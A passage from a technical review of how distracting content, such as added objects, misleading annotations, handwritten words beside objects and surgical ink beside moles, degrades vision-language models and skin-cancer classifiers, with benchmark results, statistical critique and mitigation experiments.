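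The number of descriptive phrases stayed about the same as distractors were added, but a larger share of them described the distractors. That share also rose with the area the distractors covered, up to a limit that was higher when there were more distractors. Bae and colleagues conclude that these models produce a nearly fixed amount of description and divide it according to how much of the picture each thing fills, with too little regard for what the question is about. This would explain why accuracy falls while length stays the same. The models still showed some preference for the target, since the distractors' share usually stayed below 20% even when the distractor was as large as the target.

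The link between the ratio and accuracy is partly circular. The phrases include class names, so a model that is about to answer "Bird" will probably write "bird" several times first, which raises the ratio. A ratio above 50% may therefore be a sign that the model was already going to answer wrongly, as well as a cause of the wrong answer.

Experiments that change what the model writes about provide better evidence. Bae and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, an older set of bird pictures that shows some waterbirds on land and some landbirds on water. They asked whether the bird was a waterbird or a landbird, then repeated the question with a different instruction: "Think step by step based on the foreground bird's attributes."

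| Model | Matching background | Mismatched background | Mismatched background, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 93.6% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Intern-S1-mini | 93.2% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 94.4% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 93.9% | 63.0% | 66.3% |

The instruction reduced the share of phrases about the surroundings and raised accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds by 1.8 to 4.0 points. This supports the idea that describing the wrong thing contributes to errors. But the mismatched backgrounds had lowered accuracy by 14 to 37 points, so most of the loss remained. On matching backgrounds, two of the models became slightly less accurate, presumably because they relied less on a helpful cue. These pictures differ in their backgrounds, not in added objects, so the gain from such an instruction on Idis could be larger or smaller.

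### Distract-Bench

A nine-way classification question requires little reasoning. Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether irrelevant information can disrupt a longer chain of reasoning, so they took their 800 items from MathVision and MathVista, two collections of visual maths problems, and from MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge.

People first made 100 examples by hand and explained how each addition might mislead. For the remaining items, GPT-5.5 described the image, retrieved three similar examples and wrote an editing instruction, which GPT-Image2 carried out. In one example, three circles with radii of 3, 2 and 1 touch one another, and the question asks for the area of the triangle between their centres, which is 6. The distractor is a red "30°" inside the largest circle, between two lines unrelated to the triangle. Anyone who mistakes it for an angle of the triangle gets ½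 × 5 × 4 × sin 30° = 5.

Sun and colleagues tested ten models on the 506 items that passed the checks. These are the results from June 2026:

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Distracted accuracy | Drop in points | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Base | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 | 92.1% |
| MMR1 | Reasoning | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 90.3% |
| MM-Eureka | Reasoning | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 | 88.1% |
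| R1-OneVision | Reasoning | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 | 85.2% |
| Vision-R1 | Reasoning | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 | 85.6% |
| OpenVLThinker | Reasoning | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Base | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Reasoning | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 | 95.6% |

(The drops come from unrounded accuracies, so two of them differ by 0.1 from what the table would give.)

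The smallest drops are too small to rank. GPT-5 lost a net 18 correct answers, which is clear evidence of an effect by McNemar's test only if no more than 84 answers changed in total, counting both directions. Qwen3-VL-8B lost a net six, but Sun and colleagues' figures for the overlap between its errors and those of its reasoning version imply that at least 20 answers went from right to wrong. At least 14 therefore went from wrong to right, so the McNemar statistic is at most about 1.1, far below the usual threshold of 3.84. The edits changed many of this model's answers, but there is no good evidence that they made it less accurate.

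### Reasoning models and their base models

The first six models in the table are Qwen2.5-VL-7B and five versions of it that developers trained to reason at length (MMR1, MM-Eureka, R1-OneVision, Vision-R1 and OpenVLThinker). All five lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when distractors were added, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking also lost more than its own base model. Of these six reasoning models, MM-Eureka, OpenVLThinker and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking were more accurate than their base models on clean images but less accurate on images with distractors. Only MMR1 was more accurate than its base model on both.

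Tests with corrupted images did not reveal this. Sun and colleagues applied 20 kinds of corruption to nearly 15,000 questions from eight benchmarks. On average, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 85.9% of its accuracy on clean images, and its five reasoning versions kept between 83.2% and 86.3%. The related models also tended to fail on the same questions.

Sun and colleagues explain that a reasoning model inherits its vision from the base model, so a digit that noise makes illegible to one is probably illegible to the other. Both can easily read a red "30°" added as a distractor, so the effect depends on whether the model uses it. Reasoning training can change that without changing how well the model handles blur.

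The accuracies support this account better than the comparison of individual errors does. Sun and colleagues measured shared errors by dividing the number of questions that both models lost by the number that at least one of them lost. This ratio averaged 0.675 for corruption on the eight benchmarks and 0.246 for Distract-Bench. More than half of that difference came from using different questions, since the ratio for corruption on the 506 Distract-Bench questions was only 0.380. On those 506 questions, related models agreed about which answers survived almost equally often under corruption (84.5% of cases) and with distractors (82.3%).

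It is also unclear whether the reasoning itself causes the larger losses. The reasoning versions had extra training, often with a lot of mathematics, which may have changed them in other ways. Five of the six comparisons share one base model, so they are not independent. All the models received the same open-ended prompt, so the base models could also reason before answering.

The Waterbirds comparison is slightly cleaner because Bae and colleagues used the same weights with and without reasoning for two of their four models. They switched reasoning off with a built-in option in Intern-S1-mini and an instruction not to think in GLM-4.1V. Averaged over all four pairs, the reasoning versions wrote about four times as much as the non-reasoning versions and were much less accurate on mismatched backgrounds. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* reports a similar result without distractors, finding that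 longer reasoning helps with logic and hard problems but may gradually weaken the connection to the image and cause recognition failures.

### Mentioning a distractor and being misled by it

Sun and colleagues also checked how often each model's output mentioned the distractor. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. The other nine models also mentioned it more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

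One item shows three waves, labelled A, B and C, and asks which has the highest amplitude. The correct answer is A, the tallest wave. A note added to the image marks C as having the highest frequency, which is true but irrelevant. Four of the eight open models answered C. The output of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking also mentioned the note, but it stated that frequency relates to wavelength and gave A as the answer.

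Mentioning distractors does not always harm accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned them in 37.5% of its outputs, almost twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B (19.0%), but lost far less accuracy. Vision-R1 also mentioned them in 19.0% of its outputs, but lost nearly twice as many points as Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A model may mention the distractor in a wrong answer even if the distractor didn't cause the error. GPT-5 did this on 11.3% of all items, or about 57 answers, compared with a net loss of 18 correct answers. GPT-5 probably also got some of those 57 questions wrong without the distractor. A tester looking for errors the distractor likely caused would count only wrong answers that mention it, on questions the model got right with the clean image.

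### No sham edits

Neither Idis nor Distract-Bench includes a sham edit, so the drop in both includes any harm from the redrawing.

The irrelevant distractors in Idis partly control for the effects of redrawing. The same editor drew both the irrelevant and the conflicting objects at the same resolution, so redrawing cannot easily explain why only the conflicting objects caused a steep loss of accuracy. Redrawing could still affect the difference in accuracy between clean and edited images.

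Distract-Bench has only one edited version of each image, so its drops are harder to interpret. Redrawing could have lowered a model's score by blurring a label or raised it by sharpening one, and sharpening might account for part of the 14 or more answers that Qwen3-VL-8B gained. This problem affects the comparison between reasoning and base models less, because both were tested on the same redrawn images. Redrawing could explain the gap between them only if it harmed reasoning models more, and the corruption tests suggest that reasoning models are no more sensitive to poor images.

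*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* controls for damage from editing by editing both versions of a photograph. The image editor first adds a false label, such as "This is a truck" on a car, then replaces the words with "This is a car" in the same place, style and lettering. The two pictures should then differ only in the label's wording, so any damage should affect both about equally.

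### Unusually easy questions

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 80.0% of the 506 clean Distract-Bench questions correctly. On the three collections those questions came from, it scored 25.3% (MathVision), 52.7% (MMMU) and at most 70.7% (MathVista, which Sun and colleagues ran with three different prompts). Because 80.0% is higher than all three scores, the 506 questions must be easier for this model than typical questions from those collections. The same is true of all eight open models, each of which scored higher on the 506 than on any of the three collections.

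Sun and colleagues do not report selecting questions by whether models could answer them, but the human checks may have favored questions that models find easier. A crowded diagram with many small labels is harder for a model to read and harder to edit without covering or altering something, so it would fail the checks more often.

The difficulty of the questions affects the size of the drop, though not in an obvious direction. A model can only lose answers that it got right without distractors, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy on MathVision was 25.3% without them, could not have dropped by more than 25.3 points. Easy questions leave more room for a loss, but distractors may also be less likely to change a model's answers to them.

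If the selection did favour questions that models happened to get right, some of those answers would be lucky, and almost any change to the picture could undo them. Accuracy would then fall after a sham edit too.

### Notes that look like hints

The instructions for Distract-Bench call for bright red annotations in bold type, placed near a related part of the figure. In a textbook or on a marked exam paper, a note like that is usually there to help. Several models described the added text as a "hint" in their answers, and a person might reasonably do the same. Handwritten notes in real scenes also raise the question of whether it is reasonable to treat the text as help.

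In one published item, the note clearly changes the problem. The picture shows the graph of a constant function, f(x) = c, and the question asks whether the function is even, meaning that f(−x) = f(x) for every x in its domain. The function is even without the note, but the editor added "x ≥ 0 only". A function defined only for x ≥ 0 is not even, because f(−2) has no value. Six of the eight open models gave this reason for answering that the function was not even. Their answers are marked wrong in Distract-Bench, although they are correct given the note. A blind second reviewer might have caught this. It is unknown how many of the 506 items have the same fault, but GPT-5's net loss was 18 answers, so even a handful would matter.

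The objects added in Idis belong to the scene and carry no message, so a model has less reason to take them as the point of the picture. It might still do so when an object is unusual, like a suitcase beside a lizard.

*SADL* (June 2026) provides some evidence on how vision-language models treat objects that are out of place. The researchers told the models the main subject of each picture and asked which of the other objects were distractors, with 14,617 objects to judge in all. The models were good at flagging objects of the same category as the subject. They did worst on objects that did not fit the scene, which every model too often failed to flag. The models may have treated these objects as important, or they may not have detected that the objects were odd.

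A tester could separate these possibilities for Distract-Bench by drawing the same note in the diagram's own colour and lettering, or by saying in the question that the picture may contain irrelevant notes. If the drop shrank, much of it would have come from the model's reasonable assumption about why the note was there.

### Newer models

All ten models in the Distract-Bench results date from 2024 or 2025, as do those in Idis. The scores may soon be out of date, judging by the two Qwen base models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score dropped by 6.3 points, while that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of similar size from later in 2025, dropped by 1.2.

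*Same Space or Not* (October 2026) uses edited images in a different kind of test. Models see several views of one place and have to find the view that contradicts the others, for example because an editor has removed a basketball. One model, Astra Pro, found every deleted object and every pair of swapped objects.

The test also includes views that only look contradictory. In one, the basketball is missing because the spot where it should be is outside the camera's view. In a trial with five models and 100 items, such views drew a share of the errors more than 30 percentage points higher than either ordinary view did. This figure describes how the errors were distributed among the views, so it does not measure a drop in accuracy. A view that leaves out the basketball is also a different kind of distraction from a red note on a diagram.

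## Physical distractors: written notes and ink on skin

A tester can avoid rough edges and redrawn targets by putting a real distractor in front of the camera. A paper note beside a clock, for example, has the right size and perspective and the same lighting as the clock.

Physical distractors give testers less control and a smaller sample than digital ones. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) needed nine people with nine smartphones to collect 1,162 photographs, far fewer than Idis contains. A tester can't place a paper note in a shop as precisely as a digital flanker. A matching clean image is also harder to get, because two shots never match exactly and removing the distractor on a computer reintroduces digital editing.

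### Handwritten words beside objects

In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects and showed photos of them to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts that CLIP named what was written on the label instead of the object.

SCAM measures this effect on a larger scale. Each photograph shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. For the clean version, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note. The note stays in the picture, so the drop in recognition between the two versions measures the effect of the word alone. In a third version, they typed the same word onto the blank note in the colour of the original ink.

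SCAM edits the clean images, whereas Idis edits the distracted ones. If the painted note in SCAM's clean images made objects harder to recognise, the measured drop would be too small. The error can't be large, because every vision-language model in the test scored at least 97% on those images.

CLIP and similar models do not answer questions, so Westerhoff and colleagues measured how well each image matched two labels, the object and the written word. The models turn an image into a list of numbers u and a label into another list v, and the match is scored by cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|). The label with the higher score counted as the answer. The researchers asked the VLMs "What entity is depicted in the image?" and gave them the same two options. Guessing would score 50% in both tests, so a model that scores well below 50% is mostly choosing the written word.

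These are some of the results:

| Model | No word | Handwritten word | Typed word | Drop with handwriting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% | 65.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.71% | 69.16% | 52.28% | 29.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% | 17.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% | 55.42% | 40.9 |
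| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.24% | 58.05% | 64.80% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% | 64.80% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% | 83.65% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.88% | 71.01% | 74.65% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% | 2.7 |

(The first three are CLIP-type models and the rest are VLMs. "7B" means seven billion adjustable weights.)

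Even GPT-4o's small drop, a net loss of 31 answers, is clear evidence of an effect. The model got only six clean photographs wrong, so at most six answers changed from wrong to right and at most 37 from right to wrong. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 31² / 43 = 22. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

Across the 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, and by more when the note filled more of the picture. Thirteen models lost less than one point. They had trained on relatively few images and identified only 73–91% of the clean photographs, so they had probably not learned to read. A small drop can therefore mean either that a model reads the word and ignores it or that it cannot read the word.

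### Training data, vision encoder and language model

Training data made a large difference even between versions of the same network. Two versions of ViT-B-16 each trained on a billion samples from the same pool of web images, but with different filters. One filter kept images whose captions mentioned ImageNet classes, and that version lost 6.5 points when the handwritten word was added. The other filter kept images that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches for their captions, and that version lost 27.4 points. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the second filter passed on CLIP's weakness. CLIP probably gives high ratings to pictures that contain the words of their captions, so the new network would see many examples in which reading those words is enough to match the picture to its caption.

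In a VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers and a language model uses them to write the answer. All the LLaVA models in SCAM use the CLIP encoder in the first row of the table, which on its own matched two thirds of the photographs to the written word rather than the object. Yet the version with a 34-billion-weight language model chose the right object 85% of the time, so the encoder's output must still have contained enough information to identify the object.

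Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the effect of the word, but the table only partly supports this. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion weights than with 7 billion, Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion than with 4 billion, and the 90-billion-weight Llama model did worse than the 34-billion-weight LLaVA. The largest LLaVA also uses a language model from a different family, so it differs from the smaller versions in more than size.

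To test the encoder's influence more directly, the researchers trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 with a different encoder. When tested alone, this encoder had kept 74.8% accuracy beside the handwritten words, compared with 33.9% for the original. The handwritten words still lowered the new model's accuracy by 44.2 points, from 89.7% to 45.5%, while the original model's fell by 42.5 points, from 97.2% to 54.7%. The new model was also less accurate on clean images, and the researchers had not tuned the training for the new encoder, so this one experiment doesn't establish how much of a VLM's error comes from its encoder. Telling the VLMs "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" also made little difference.

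### Handwritten and typed words

Typed words are much easier to produce than paper notes, so it matters whether they have the same effect. The average drops in accuracy were similar for the VLMs. For the CLIP-type models, typed words lowered accuracy by 36 points on average, compared with 26 for paper notes, perhaps because a standard typeface is easier to read than handwriting.

Handwritten and typed words did not always mislead a model on the same photographs. On average, a VLM chose the written word on 325 photographs when it was handwritten and 297 when it was typed, but only 201 photographs were in both groups. The overlap was larger for CLIP-type models with a clean accuracy above 90%, which were also misled by typed words on 95% of the photographs where handwriting misled them. A test with typed words can therefore estimate a VLM's average drop in accuracy fairly well, but is less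 useful for predicting which photographs will cause errors.

The typed words were still on paper notes, with real shadows and perspective, so the result may not apply to text drawn directly onto an image, as in part of Idis.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found that the effect of words pasted into images can predict the effect of physical ones. They asked VLMs yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. To measure how much a model relied on text, they took its error rate when the pasted word named an absent object and subtracted its error rate when the word named the object that was there, which controlled for the pasting itself. They ranked nine models that they had not used to design the measure, and the order closely matched a ranking by how often SCAM's paper notes misled the models (a rank correlation of 0.93).

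A model's reliance on text did not reliably predict its reliance on the rest of the scene. Across 18 models, the correlation between the two was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.20. A good score on SCAM is therefore no evidence that a model will resist being misled by other objects in the scene, such as a birdcage.

### Surgical ink beside moles

Doctors often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole to mark where they intend to cut. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether this ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin).

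The researchers photographed 130 pigmented spots (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) before and after marking the skin with violet surgical ink. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flagged, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it cleared:

| Version | Melanomas flagged | Sensitivity | Benign moles cleared | Specificity |
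|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 95.7% | 90 of 107 | 84.1% |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 100% | 49 of 107 | 45.8% |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 100% | 104 of 107 | 97.2% |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The model flagged 39 unmarked photographs, of which 22 (56%) showed melanomas, and 81 marked ones, of which 23 (28%) did. Overall accuracy fell from 86.2% to 55.4%.

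Specificity was 13 points higher in the cropped photographs than in the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. It also removed surrounding skin and made the mole fill more of the picture. Comparing the unmarked and marked photographs therefore measures the ink's effect better.

A tester who measured only sensitivity would have recorded a slight improvement, but the gain was a single melanoma, too few to mean anything. Sensitivity also ignores false alarms, so a classifier that labels every mole as melanoma scores 100%.

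The failure also looks small when measured by the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary measure. The AUC is the probability that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign mole, and it fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the scores of both melanomas and benign moles, so their order changed little, but it pushed many benign moles above the fixed threshold at which the classifier flags a melanoma.

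### Why ink raises false alarms

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, which would be unsurprising because doctors mark the moles that worry them. A classifier trained on such images can reduce its training errors by treating ink as evidence of cancer.

Suppose 30% of the melanomas in a training set have ink beside them, but only 5% of the benign moles. (These numbers are invented.) If ink is otherwise unrelated to how a mole looks, the classifier should learn this rule:

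odds of melanoma with ink = odds from the mole alone × (30% / 5%).

The ink multiplies the odds by six. A mole that looks 20% likely to be a melanoma has odds of 1 to 4. Ink raises the odds to 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%, which is above an alarm level of 50%.

Treating ink as a sign of melanoma works only while doctors mark suspicious moles more often than harmless ones. In the marked version of the test, every mole had ink beside it, so the ink carried no information, but the classifier still treated it as evidence. The ink was an aligned distractor beside a melanoma and a conflicting one beside a benign mole, which explains why specificity fell sharply while sensitivity did not.

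With other training images, an artefact could instead hide melanomas. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, used a public archive in which several thousand benign moles had a large coloured disc beside them. Their networks learned to use the discs as a cue, so a disc beside a melanoma might have made it look harmless. The researchers cropped out the discs before the main experiment.

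### The same product in clinics

*Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the same product at two Australian clinics. Doctors photographed 373 suspicious moles and other pigmented spots before removing them for laboratory examination. The classifier flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas (a sensitivity of 63.2%) and cleared 139 of the 259 other spots (a specificity of 53.7%). Earlier American and European studies of the product had found sensitivities of 82–97% and specificities of 79–89%.

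The Australian test was hard because every spot had already looked suspicious to an experienced doctor. It did not compare marked skin with unmarked skin, so it does not measure the harm done by ink. But it shows that the classifier's performance can vary greatly between groups of patients even without deliberate distractors, so the 38-point loss of specificity from ink is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere.

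### Setting limits on artefacts

Comparing images with and without ink does not show how much ink a classifier can tolerate. Petrie and colleagues tested tolerance to blur, motion, colour shifts, brightness and saturation by applying each to skin images at several strengths. These are corruptions rather than distractors, but the same method could work for distractors such as ink.

They trained two networks on two tasks, recognising melanoma and deciding whether a spot needed a biopsy. For each strength, they measured specificity at a fixed sensitivity. They set the largest acceptable loss equal to the gap between expert and average dermatologists in an earlier study. One of the networks, Wide ResNet, had a specificity of 85% on the melanoma task without added artefacts. By this standard, 81% was acceptable and 80% was not:

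| Artefact | Strongest acceptable level tested | Specificity | Next level | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (spread in pixels) | 1.00 | 83% | 2.17 | 74% |
| Motion blur (spread in pixels) | 1.00 | 84% | 2.50 | 80% |
| Red shift (on a scale of 255) | 37.0 | 81% | 55.5 | 79% |
| Blue shift (on a scale of 255) | 18.5 | 82% | 37.0 | 77% |
| Darkening (share of original brightness) | 0.80 | 82% | 0.60 | 72% |
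| Brightening (multiple of original brightness) | 1.20 | 82% | 1.40 | 74% |
| Saturation (multiple of original) | 1.75 | 83% | none tested | – |

The limits depend on the task. Motion blur of 2.50 pixels was too much for recognising melanoma, but the same type of network could tolerate 4.00 pixels when deciding on biopsies. Petrie and colleagues call their numbers preliminary because the dataset was fairly small.

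To apply the method to ink, a tester could vary the size of the mark or its distance from the mole, but would need to measure specificity differently. Keeping sensitivity fixed means choosing a new alarm level for each strength of artefact, whereas a device in use keeps the same one (a score of 0.50 for the product in the Australian clinics). If ink raised every score by the same amount, specificity at a fixed sensitivity would not change, but the device would raise many more false alarms. A limit for ink should therefore use the device's own alarm level.

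### How common the artefacts are

Petrie and colleagues note that an artefact's importance depends on how often it occurs as well as on the harm it does. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *DermArtifactDB*, counted seven kinds of artefact in 20,211 images from three public collections. These are the shares of images with the three most common kinds:

| Artefact | ISIC-2019 (19,000 images) | Derm7pt (1,011 images) | PH2 (200 images) |
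|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 56.8% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Gel bubbles | 37.2% | 76.2% | 34.0% |
| Dark corners | 32.7% | 1.7% | 92.0% |

Rulers appear in 20.3% of the ISIC-2019 images and in none of the PH2 images. Ink appears in only three PH2 images, so a test on that collection would provide almost no evidence about ink. Images from clinics may differ from those in all three collections.

The percentages include every image with any visible trace, so one thin hair at the edge of an image counts as much as thick hair across the mole. Two automatic methods produced the labels, and a dermatologist and a computer-vision researcher settled the cases where the methods disagreed. They also checked a sample of the ISIC-2019 labels on which the methods had agreed, and corrected 2.8% of the sample.

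Such differences between collections can affect test results. In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) tested two groups of classifiers on PH2, where most images have dark corners. The group trained on the HAM collection correctly identified only 30.9% of the benign moles (its specificity). Cropping out the corners raised this to 65.8%, while sensitivity fell only from 95.5% to 93.5%. For the group trained on ISIC images, cropping raised specificity from 85.4% to 89.4% but lowered sensitivity from 82.0% to 67.5%.

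Maron and colleagues think both groups had learned to associate dark corners with melanoma to different degrees. Cropping also changes the resolution and can remove part of the mole, so the corners may not explain the whole difference. The researchers warn that the result for surgical ink may not apply to other classifiers either, because the effect of an artefact depends on the training images.

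DermArtifactDB provides artifact labels for images that already have a diagnosis. Before training a classifier on those images, a developer can count how often ink or dark corners appear with melanomas and with benign moles.

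## Experiments that remove, block or train against distractors

Suppose a model labels a dog "bird" when there is a birdcage beside it. To check whether the cage caused the error, a tester can erase the cage from the image and run the model again. If the answer changes to "dog", that supports the explanation, but it does not prove that the cage was the only cause. The dog may also have been small or badly lit, and the model might have labeled it correctly even beside the cage if it had been larger or brighter.

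Removal can also have side effects. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a photograph of a garden spider on its web. When a mask covered the spider, the classifier's labels for patches of background changed from "spider web" to "garden spider". The labels changed in the same way when the researchers painted the spider out of the picture before masking the same spot. The web alone therefore doesn't explain the change, and the mask must have contributed to it, at least in this picture.

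Removing a harmful distractor may not restore accuracy. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared a CLIP model with a diffusion classifier, which picks the label that best helps an image generator reconstruct the picture. Without any background, the CLIP model scored 97.1%, about the same as on the original pictures. The diffusion classifier scored 81.3%, below its original accuracy. Removing the background may have taken away useful as well as misleading evidence.

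### Irrelevant pictures and black ones

Huynh and colleagues used removal, blocking and retraining to study how whole irrelevant pictures distract vision models. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, each answerable from one picture, and added up to five irrelevant pictures in random order. The questions concern sizes, counts, distances and spatial relations. Where a question referred to a coloured box on the target picture, they drew similar boxes on the distractors so that a model could not find the target by its box alone. They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision, each with seven or eight billion parameters.

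With five distractors, the models lost 13.3 points on average. The black pictures used as a control account for 3.2 of those points, and the content of the distractors accounts for the other 10.1. The split varied between datasets. On CLEVR, a set of simple rendered shapes, Qwen2.5-VL lost 1.7 points with black pictures and 20.0 with real distractors. On MIMIC, a counting test, it lost 4.0 points with black pictures and 5.2 with real distractors, so most of the loss there would probably remain even if the model ignored the content of every distractor.

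### Finding the right picture is not enough

A model with six pictures can fail because it uses the wrong one (selection failure), or because the others disturb its answer even after it has found the right one (interference). To separate the two, Huynh and colleagues changed how they asked the question. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL with five distractors:

| Condition | Average accuracy | Share of the loss recovered |
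|---|---|---|
| Target picture alone | 80.5% | – |
| Six pictures, ordinary question | 67.4% | – |
| Model picks a picture, then answers with all six present | 68.8% | 11% |
| Prompt names the right picture, all six present | 69.7% | 18% |
| Model picks a picture, and the tester deletes the others | 76.7% | 71% |

Qwen2.5-VL picked the right picture 82–99% of the time, depending on the collection, so picking the wrong one can explain only a small part of its loss of accuracy. Even on the questions where it had picked correctly, answering with all six pictures present recovered only 25% of the loss. Deleting the other five pictures necessarily restored all the lost accuracy on those questions, because the model then received the same input as in the clean test.

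The 18% is an average of very different results. Naming the picture raised accuracy by 11.6 points on CLEVR, recovering 58% of the loss, and by 11.4 points on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, recovering just under half. On the other three collections it lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points. Under the stricter rule, which requires a correct answer with the options in every order, naming the picture lowered the overall score from 51.4% to 45.6%.

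The longer prompt may therefore have done some harm of its own. It also contained different instructions about the format of the answer. To measure that harm, a tester could use the same prompt with the target picture alone, but the study has no such condition. Without it, the 18% may understate how much of the loss came from selection failure. (Prompting also had a modest effect in the Idis study, where an instruction to focus on the foreground bird recovered two to four points.)

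With five distractors, LLaVA-OneVision picked the right picture only 26–34% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. With three distractors, it chose the second picture in 35–60% of cases, although the target was equally likely to be in any position. For this model, deleting the pictures it had not chosen lowered accuracy, because the target was often among them.

### Blocking attention

A VLM divides its input into tokens, which stand for small patches of a picture or pieces of text, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each token with information from the tokens before it. Attention determines how much information comes from each one:

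update of token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Here vⱼ is the information from token j and aᵢⱼ is its weight. The weights for each token add up to 1. Information can thus pass from the patches that show a wineglass to the word "wineglass" in a question, and from that word to later tokens.

Qwen2.5-VL produces its answer at the last token. Averaged over the layers, this token gave only about 5% of its attention to the pictures, even when there were six. The words of the question gave the pictures 10–15% of their attention. The target's share of that attention fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five. Huynh and colleagues therefore suspected that distractors affect the answer indirectly, through the words of the question.

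A high attention weight doesn't prove that the information changes the answer, so they blocked connections to find out. This is an attention knockout. The weights come from scores sᵢⱼ:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Setting token i's attention score for token j to minus infinity makes the corresponding weight zero, so token i receives nothing directly from token j in that layer. The weights on the remaining tokens still sum to one.

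The researchers did this in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 (numbered from 0), with five distractors present. They used 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without distractors, and 4,118 that it answered correctly with and without them, judged by the stricter rule.

| Blocked connections | Failures repaired | Correct answers disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 56% | 5% |
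| From distractors to the text after the pictures | 47% | 5% |
| From distractors to the last token only | 3% | 2% |
| From all earlier input to each picture | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the path to the text repaired about 1,100 answers and disrupted about 200. Blocking only the direct path to the last token did almost nothing, so most of the effect must pass through other text. The repair rate was 44–54% across the five collections. The same block repaired 19% of failures when applied in the early layers and 7% in the late ones, so the middle layers matter most.

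The last row of the table shows a block that other researchers had proposed to stop information leaking between pictures. It still lets information pass from the distractors to the question. It also cuts the target off from the text before it, which may be one reason it disrupts so many correct answers.

Some failures may be so borderline that almost any disturbance would repair them. On BLINK, a test of basic perception, blocking connections between pictures repaired 53% of the 89 failures, slightly more than the 49% repaired by blocking connections from distractors to text, but it also disrupted 46% of the correct answers. The low disruption rate of the distractor-to-text block is therefore as important as its repair rate. A further control could be to block the same number of random connections.

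Cutting the connections from the distractors to everything else in all 28 layers corrected 76% of failures. The other 24% must have another cause, perhaps the length of the input, since the blocked pictures still take up space in it. A knockout also requires someone to identify the distractors first, so it is more useful for explaining errors than for preventing them.

### Training for consistent answers

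To reduce errors without labelling the distractors in use, Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to give similar answers with and without them. They call the method answer consistency regularization. It uses 12,708 training questions, each with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 distractors, and minimises

L = L_CE + (λ / 4) Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_N), summed over N = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. p₀ holds the probabilities of the answer options without distractors, and p_N those with N distractors. λ sets how much consistency counts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

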